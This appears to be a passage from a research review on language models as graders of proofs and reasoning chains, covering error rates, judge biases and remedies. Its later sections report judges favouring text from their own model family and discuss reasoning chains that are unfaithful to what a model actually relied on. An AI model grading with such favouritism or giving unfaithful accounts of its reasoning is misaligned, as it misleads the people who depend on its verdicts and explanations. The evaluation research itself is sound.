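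Proofs that take a valid alternative route are harder to grade. Ma and colleagues tried one prompt that let the grader match other approaches to the marking scheme's stages, and another that told it to penalise any deviation from the scheme. The flexible prompt worked better for o3 (average error 0.96 versus 1.10). The strict prompt worked better for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which otherwise gave too much credit. A weaker grader may agree more closely with experts overall when it follows a rule that is unfair to original solutions. Luong and colleagues also found that their automatic grader was sometimes too harsh on unconventional proofs.

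Taking the median of five o3 scores reduced the average error to 0.93. This combined grader came within one point of the experts 77.7% of the time, while experts came within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. It was still good enough for choosing among proofs. From 16 attempts at each of 29 problems, it picked proofs that experts scored at 4.14 on average. Perfect choices would have averaged 4.62, and choices by a grader limited to the labels "correct" and "incorrect" averaged 2.48.

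Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about partial credit in *RefGrader*. On 90 solutions they had scored from 1 to 4, models reliably flagged wrong proofs but were poorly calibrated on how much credit to give. Agreement with their scores improved when the system first derived a marking scheme from reference solutions. This approach is useful when nobody has written a marking scheme.

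#### A harder test in 2026

Ospanov and colleagues planted errors in solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems, choosing each error to cost a particular number of points. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. If *O*ᵢⱼ is how often one judge gives *i* points and the other gives *j*, and *E*ᵢⱼ is how often this would happen by chance, then

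κ = 1 − Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*O*ᵢⱼ / Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*E*ᵢⱼ, with *w*ᵢⱼ = (*i* − *j*)² / 49.

A disagreement of 3 points therefore counts nine times as much as a disagreement of 1.

Two experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.76. Every model stayed below 0.70 with a marking scheme and a reference solution, and the best model reached 0.53 without them. Adding them made some small models worse, including GPT-5 mini, because these models often failed to follow the reference solution.

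Many of the graders were too generous. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, gave 1.4 points too many on average. The grading schemes may be part of the reason. Ospanov and colleagues deducted heavily for errors in fundamental parts of a proof, because later parts depend on them. They note that the 2026 USAMO schemes spell out such deductions, which suggests that the 2025 schemes given to the models did not.

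They also proposed a new method, MABGrader. The model first writes a defence of every possible grade from 0 to 7. It then acts as a judge and rates how fair one of these grades is, over 16 rounds. After trying each grade once, the program picks the grade *g* with the highest value of

average rating of *g* + *c*√(2 ln *t* / *N*),

where *t* is the round, *N* is how often the judge has already rated *g*, and *c* is a constant, here 0.25. The second term is larger for grades that have had few ratings, so an unlucky first rating doesn't rule a grade out. The table compares this with a majority vote over 16 attempts using the prompt by Ma and colleagues.

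| Model | Majority vote | MABGrader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

Ospanov and colleagues report a 26.4% improvement, the average of the four models' percentage gains. The best grader did not improve, so the method seems more useful for improving poor graders than for exceeding the best current performance. With only 48 proofs, small differences in kappa are unreliable.

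Models have become much better at writing proofs. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena evaluation platform, reports a score of 98% for GPT-5.5 on the 2026 USAMO. A jury of models graded the solutions first, and people then reviewed every one. For two undergraduate competitions, the organisers' own juries graded the models' work, and one jury didn't know that a model had written it. *GTBench* (2026), a test of graph theory, also uses three human evaluators for its 11 graduate-level proofs, because its developers did not consider a model judge reliable enough by itself.

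Overall agreement is a poor measure of a grader when nearly all proofs are right. Collections in which most proofs fail can't directly show how many of the grader's warnings would be false alarms if nearly all proofs were right. None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026, so today's best graders probably do better.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a precise formal language. The user states the theorem in that language and builds the proof from definitions, axioms and results that Lean has already checked. Lean accepts any proof in which every step follows by its rules. It rejects a proof with any gap, without partial credit, so no judge has to decide whether the gap is acceptable.

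Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original. Another USAMO 2025 problem asks for a proof that, given positive integers *k* and *d*, some number *N* exists such that, for every odd *n* greater than *N*, the digits of *n*ᵏ in base 2*n* all exceed *d*. Suppose a translator swaps the order and writes that for every odd *n* there is some *N* such that, if *n* is greater than *N*, the digits all exceed *d*. This is trivially true, because we can choose *N* equal to *n*, and then *n* is not greater than *N*. Lean would accept a very short proof of it, but the original problem would remain unsolved. Checking the statement takes mathematical judgement, but a statement is usually much shorter than its proof.

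Translating a student's proof into Lean can also hide gaps in it. If the translator fills them in, Lean confirms the theorem without checking the student's own proof. Ma and colleagues describe automatic translation as brittle, which is one reason they grade proofs in ordinary language.

Formal proofs have also been harder for models to produce. On a set of university competition problems in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote correct ordinary proofs for almost 83%, while the best public model for Lean solved less than 19%. A more elaborate private system, Seed-Prover, solved 50%. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that in May 2026 models still couldn't use Lean reliably on difficult research problems, and that some recent systems could cost over $50 per problem. These figures are for writing formal proofs, which Lean can then check automatically.

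### Medicine and student code

Most professional arguments can't be formalized in Lean, because they depend on observations and on what a profession considers adequate. There is also much less evidence on model graders in these fields than in mathematics.

In *Breaking Failure Cascades*, a model answered questions about medical images, and GPT-5 mini graded each sentence of its reasoning. The grader had the right answer and an expert's reasoning. A sentence passed if it agreed with the expert's reasoning or contributed to the right answer. The second criterion allows for other valid ways to reach a diagnosis, but a sentence that simply names the right answer also meets it, so a lucky guess could pass.

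One medical student applied the same criteria to 355 steps from 100 answers and agreed with GPT-5 mini on 84.8% of the pass-or-fail verdicts (kappa 0.709). These figures imply chance agreement of about 48%, so the result isn't due to one verdict being far more common. But the two disagreed on 54 steps, and with a single rater we can't tell who was right, or whether a second student or an experienced radiologist would have agreed with the first student more often than GPT-5 mini did. The human rights court study had three raters, so it was possible to compare their verdicts and find that they often disagreed.

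The researchers used GPT-5 mini's verdicts as a reward in training, then repeated the evaluation with other judges. Training reduced the share of first errors that came early in the reasoning from 58.6% to 13.4% with GPT-5 mini as the judge, and from 52.3% to 19.4% with GPT-5.4. The improvement therefore held under a judge that hadn't supplied the reward, though it was smaller.

*Reasoning Trajectories for Socratic Debugging of Student Code* requires a reasoning chain to be more than valid. The chain must disprove a student's false belief about programming using a test that the student's code fails, without relying on the fact that the student has misunderstood. In one example, a student thinks that Python's `pop` method takes the value to delete from a list, when it actually takes a position. A step explaining how `pop` works would be true and relevant, but it would fail this standard because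 it gives away the answer.

The judge and an expert programmer agreed on 23 of 30 chains, or 76.7%. With so small a sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 59% to 88%, so the judge could be a poor grader or a good one. The researchers give no kappa, and chance agreement could be high. On the full set of problems, the judge passed between 85% and 91% of the chains from the three model configurations in the sample. If the judge and the expert had each passed 26 of the 30 chains, they would have agreed on about 77% by chance alone. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had also written ten of the 30 chains.

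The researchers consider 76.7% a conservative figure, because the expert objected when the judge overlooked loose terminology. For example, some chains used "conditional expression" for any true-or-false condition, although in Python the term means a particular kind of expression. That may be harmless when talking with a beginner, but the judge's instructions required every technical claim to be accurate. A second expert could have shown whether programmers agree on how strictly to apply that rule.

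## Why graders accept bad reasoning or reject good reasoning

When GPT-3.5 Turbo judged whole chains at once, it mostly made false acceptances, meaning it passed wrong reasoning. GPT-4 made a false rejection in the ping-pong problem, where it failed correct reasoning because it reported an error that wasn't there.

Whether a grader's verdict is correct depends on what it is meant to check. Suppose a problem asks how many times Peter can go to the cinema with 28 dollars, and a chain of reasoning reaches the right answer, two, through a confused step about popcorn. Passing the chain is correct if the grader is meant to check answers, but it is a false acceptance if the grader is meant to check reasoning.

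Two rates describe these mistakes:

α = wrong items accepted / all wrong items

β = right items rejected / all right items

A grader that accepts everything has an α of 1 and a β of 0, and one that rejects everything has an α of 0 and a β of 1. A low value of either rate therefore means little without the other.

### Trading one mistake for the other

The easiest way to reduce false rejections is to make a grader accept more, but some of the extra items it accepts will be wrong. Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026), in *LUCID*, measured this cost on 1,000 steps from PRM800K, of which 916 were sound. Their grader, which they call GPT-5 mini although they list its version as GPT-5.4 mini, was too strict. In one test they raised its acceptance rate to the experts' level without having it reread the steps. In another they told it how strict it had been and had it grade the steps again. The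 published rates imply these counts:

| Version | Sound steps rejected (of 916) | Wrong steps caught (of 84) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 144 | 18 |
| Higher acceptance rate, no rereading | 77 | 7 |
| Graded again after feedback | 76 | 17 |

Both changes nearly halved the false rejections, but the first also made the grader miss 11 of the 18 errors it had caught before. Rereading avoided almost all of these new misses. The grader still missed four fifths of the wrong steps, perhaps partly because PRM800K's annotators had marked some steps neutral and the test counted these as wrong. Murugaboopathy and colleagues conclude that the feedback made the grader less strict but no better at telling sound steps from unsound ones. On a sample with equal numbers of sound and unsound steps, its accuracy rose only from 57.1% to 58.3%.

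Graders also differ from each other in which mistake they tend to make. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, list these percentages for PRMBench:

| Grader | Sound steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5 | 21.2 |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.4 | 30.7 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3 | 50.9 |
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 58.2 |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3 | 73.9 |

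One paper traces the leniency of many trained graders to their training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct, so a model trained to match the labels one at a time can do fairly well by approving most steps. The paper instead trains graders on pairs of right and wrong continuations of the same partial solution, teaching them to score the right one higher. This cut false acceptances on PRMBench from 69.3% to 47.1%. However, many of the "wrong" continuations are steps taken from later in the same solution, which may be true but come too early. Training on these could also teach a grader to reject a valid shortcut.

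How much each mistake matters depends on the use. Suppose a share *p* of a model's solutions are right, and a program picks at random from those the grader accepts. With unlimited attempts, the chance of picking a right one is

*p*(1 − β) / [*p*(1 − β) + (1 − *p*)α].

If *p* is 0.3, α is 0.5 and β is 0, the chance that an accepted attempt is correct is 0.46, and more attempts will not raise it. If α is 0, the chance is 1 for any β below 1. Agrawal and colleagues conclude from these two cases that false acceptances limit the result while false rejections only slow the search. But the claim about false rejections holds only when α is 0. Raising β to 0.5 in the first case lowers the chance from 0.46 to 0.30, which is no better than picking without a grader.

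In scientific discovery, avoiding false rejections may matter more than avoiding false acceptances. Valid candidates are rare, and a human expert reviews only the candidates the grader accepts, so the expert can catch a false acceptance but never sees a false rejection. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) therefore caps false rejections and tries to reject as many bad candidates as possible within that limit.

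General-purpose models tend to accept too many wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* cites a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to competition problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A trained grader, AceMath-7B-RM, erred in the other direction on a different test, accepting 2.0% of artificially corrupted responses and rejecting 39.2% of correct ones. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small judges, 60 to 65% of the mistakes by the three best were false acceptances. They also rejected some correct solutions that used unusual notation or non-standard derivations. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) proposes testing this weakness directly by keeping the equation the same and changing only the route to its solution.

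### How a visible chain sways the judge

A reasoning chain gives a judge more evidence about an answer, but it can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had ten models judge the same answers twice, once with the answer alone and once with the chain as well. They took 500 questions from each of four datasets, two on facts and two on mathematics. The judges had to reply without reasoning first, saying "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise. A judge that rejected a correct answer may therefore only have been unsure about it.

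The table covers Qwen3-8B's answers to Natural Questions (NQ), a set of factual questions. Only 23.2% of the answers were right. Tu and colleagues report both kinds of mistake as shares of all the answers, and this report converts those shares to α and β, given as percentages.

| Judge | α, answer only | α, with chain | β, answer only | β, with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 86 | 16 | 4 |
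| Llama3-70B | 58 | 74 | 6 | 6 |
| GLM4-Z1-32B | 19 | 57 | 25 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 29 | 11 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45 | 23 | 9 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 | 8 | 9 | 44 |

The researchers class the first three judges as weak, based on the judges' size and accuracy on such questions. The chain made all three accept more wrong answers. In one example, the question is who the girl is in the music video for Green Day's "21 Guns". The chain starts by placing the song on the wrong album and continues coherently to a wrong name, so a judge that looks mainly for consistency has little basis for rejecting the answer.

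With the chain, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude rejected many more wrong answers, but also more right ones. The share of right answers that Claude rejected rose from 9% to 44%. Its overall accuracy still rose from 75.8% to 84.0% because most of the answers in this set were wrong. On a set with mostly right answers, the same change would have lowered its accuracy.

Strong judges lost their advantage when a strong model, DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote the chains. On NQ, showing GPT-4o these chains raised its false acceptance rate from 17% to 87%, and showing them to Claude raised its rate from 12% to 63%. Tu and colleagues suggest that the chains look plausible and well organised even when the answer is wrong.

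Easy test sets can hide the harm of showing a judge the chain of reasoning. On GSM8K, 94% of Qwen3-8B's answers were right. When the same model judged those answers, seeing the chain raised its accuracy from 75.2% to 94.6%. But with the chain it accepted 99% of the answers, and accepting all of them would have scored 94.0%. On 140 answers to harder mathematics problems, half of them wrong, seeing the chain lowered its accuracy from 67.9% to 57.9%.

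#### Changing the fluency and the facts

Tu and colleagues tested what in the chain was affecting the judges by adding four true but irrelevant statements to it, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. They then replaced some of these with false versions, such as an orbit of 100 days. The answer stayed the same throughout. The table shows the percentage of answers each judge accepted on an NQ sample in which 44.8% were right.

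| Judge | Original chain | True statements at the start | True statements at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 97.2 | 92.8 | 95.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0 | 61.0 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4o | 48.6 | 18.4 | 39.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Irrelevant statements made the judges accept fewer answers, and the drop was usually larger when the statements came first. For the strong judges, the drop came mostly from rejecting correct answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted 1% of the answers when 44.8% were correct, so it must have rejected about 98% of the correct ones. By the same calculation, GPT-4o rejected at least 59% of the correct answers.

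The false statements had a less regular effect. One false statement at the start lowered GPT-4o's acceptance rate from 18.4% to 13.4%, but GPT-4o accepted the two versions with the most falsehoods 7.8% and 23.4% of the time. The judges seem to react to falsehoods, but not in proportion to how many there are.

Tu and colleagues describe the inserted true statements as a test of fluency, but each statement is well written, so the test mainly disrupts the chain's relevance and coherence. It shows that judges are less likely to accept reasoning with an obvious interruption, but it is weaker evidence that smooth writing wins their approval. Testing that would require rewriting the same reasoning in better and worse prose.

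### Problems the grader cannot solve

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested how far grading depends on being able to solve the problem, using the same models as solvers and graders on nine tasks. Models that solved more problems were generally more accurate graders. Grading helped least on tasks that rely on recalling facts, where confirming an obscure fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it. Checking a finished sudoku, by contrast, is much easier than solving one.

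They measured usefulness by "verifier gain", the share of accepted solutions that are right minus the share of all solutions that are right. In the NQ results above, showing the graders the chain lowered Qwen3-8B's gain from 11 points to 2 and raised Claude's from 26 to 46.

The usual remedy is to give the grader the information it can't work out itself. *EngTrace*, which tests engineering problems, cites a finding by Krumdick and colleagues that language-model judges without a correct reference agree with experts mainly on questions the models can answer themselves. Its own grader is given the correct value of every intermediate quantity in the standard solution. A program first looks for these values in the response, and a language model then judges any the program missed. Compared with expert labels on 300 responses, the program alone had an F1 of 0.926, and adding the model raised this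 to 0.958. These scores may be slightly too high because the developers used the same responses to adjust the settings.

That comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of knowing the values. The proof-grading tests by Ma and colleagues come closer to isolating it. In those tests, adding only a reference solution cut GPT-5's average error by less than a fifth.

### Judging the steps by the answer

A grader that knows or works out the right answer may check the steps less carefully when the chain reaches that answer. *EngTrace* planted 60 misstated rules in solutions with correct answers, and four language-model judges marked at most about a third of them as errors. This result is consistent with judges relying on the final answer, but a judge could also miss a misstated rule because it doesn't know the correct one.

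Checks that ignore the answer can catch some kinds of error. *EngTrace* redoes each calculation it can parse in a response, and of the 189 warnings an expert judged, 171 pointed to real errors. But this check caught none of the 60 misstated rules, because the arithmetic after a wrong rule can still be correct. Even combined with a model that checked each step, it found only 36% of the flawed steps that experts had marked in solutions with correct answers.

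Judging by the answer can also cause false rejections. Solutions with wrong answers in *EngTrace* still contained about half of the expected milestones, and experts traced most of the wrong answers to calculation errors. A grader that marked down every step because the final answer was wrong would reject a lot of sound work. GPT-4 with a plain prompt made the opposite mistake and overrated chains with wrong answers, so the final answer does not influence every grader in the same way.

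One way to remove the answer's influence is to judge the steps with the answer hidden, as the human annotators did in *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*. This works less well for a chain than for a single step, because the last line of a chain usually reveals the answer.

### Favouring the same model family

A model may be more lenient towards text from itself or from related models. Lu and colleagues found that graders that were good at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and from models in their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Graders also accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own, even when those models came from other families.

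Related models may miss the same errors, so this isn't necessarily favouritism. Researchers have to control for the actual quality of the text to distinguish favouritism from shared weaknesses.

*Play Favorites* (2025) compared scores after controlling for quality. GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored their own text higher, while two older Claude models showed almost no bias and Llama 3 8B scored its own text lower. GPT and Claude judges also gave higher scores to text from other models in their families, but Llama and Mistral judges didn't. The bias was small, comparable to about 0.02 in score, but it could be enough to reverse the ranking of two closely matched models.

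*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no preference among judges for answers from their own model family. It compared each judge's scores with human scores for three answers to the same question, then subtracted the differences shared by judges from other families. The remaining preference was between −0.035 and +0.028 standard deviations for the three families, no more than chance would produce. Self-judging also made little difference in Tu and colleagues' study. Qwen3-8B wrongly accepted its own answers in 30.8% of all cases when it judged them immediately after writing them, and in 30.9% when it judged them separately with the reasoning chain visible.

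These results don't settle whether judges prefer output from their own model family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites other recent work that found this preference in grading with rubrics. It also proposes recording the probability each judge assigns to the text it scores, to test whether familiar wording explains the preference.

Whatever the cause, the remedy is to use a grader from a different model family than the model that wrote the solution. This gave the largest verifier gain in Lu and colleagues' tests, while self-checking gave the smallest. Self-checking added almost nothing for recent reasoning models, probably because they already check their work as they write. Qwen3 models did this in 96% of their solutions, compared with 1 to 2% for Llama3 models. A large panel of graders helps less than its size suggests. *Checking the Checkers* reports that nine leading judges provided only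 about as much information as two independent votes.

### Length and style

Judges sometimes prefer a longer response when a shorter one is just as good. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested how consistent a model's verdicts remained under this and several other biases. Without reasoning first, the model was only about 74% consistent in the length test. Letting it reason before its verdict made it more consistent under every bias tested, by 5 to 12 points on a set of difficult chat responses. These results measure consistency rather than accuracy, and gains on chat responses may not carry over to grading proofs or calculations.

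When graders judge single steps, they can be stricter with longer ones. The grader in *LUCID* accepted 83.7% of steps with 100 to 200 characters and 62.2% of those with 200 to 500, although experts considered about 92% of each group sound. It also became stricter later in a chain, accepting 59.9% of steps in the last fifth, where 92.1% were sound. Longer steps tend to come later, so these figures don't show how much of the strictness is due to length alone.

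Murugaboopathy and colleagues told the grader which kinds of step it had underrated and that it was too strict on later steps. In a separate test on steps from the second half of chains, this feedback reduced the gap between the grader's acceptance rate and the experts' from 18.4 to 8.5 points. However, telling the grader only how far its overall acceptance rate was from the experts' improved accuracy about as much as the full feedback did.

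This remedy requires several hundred expert labels and suits a grader that is capable but too strict. On a balanced set of web-browsing tasks, the grader's acceptance rate was already within 0.4 points of the true rate, and feedback pushed it 38.6 points away. Murugaboopathy and colleagues therefore check for a clear bias before giving feedback, and discard the new grades if they don't reduce the bias on fresh labels.

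### Correct reasoning and faithful reasoning

Even a grader that avoids all of these mistakes may reveal little about how a model reached its answer, because correct reasoning need not be faithful to what the model relied on. Suppose one model computes 42 / 14 = 3 to find that Peter can afford three visits, while another has memorized the answer from its training data and writes the same line. Both chains deserve full marks for correctness, but only the first is faithful, and a grader that reads only the text can't tell them apart.

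In another version of their undisclosed-hint test, Liu and colleagues gave the model the main subgoals from its first response as a private outline for a second attempt. For Qwen3-30B, unfaithfulness, meaning dependence on steps other than the stated premises, rose from 26.0% to 32.8% on questions that require combining several facts, but by only about one percentage point on two sets of mathematics problems.

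These unfaithfulness scores were only weakly related to correctness. Liu and colleagues compared right and wrong responses using Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong response has a higher unfaithfulness score than a randomly chosen right one, minus the chance that it has a lower score. Delta was 0.19 and 0.15 on the mathematics sets, where wrong responses tended to be slightly less faithful, and −0.18 on the questions combining several facts, where they tended to be slightly more faithful.

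An ordinary grader couldn't calculate these scores, because they depend on the model's next-word probabilities, which the finished text doesn't include.
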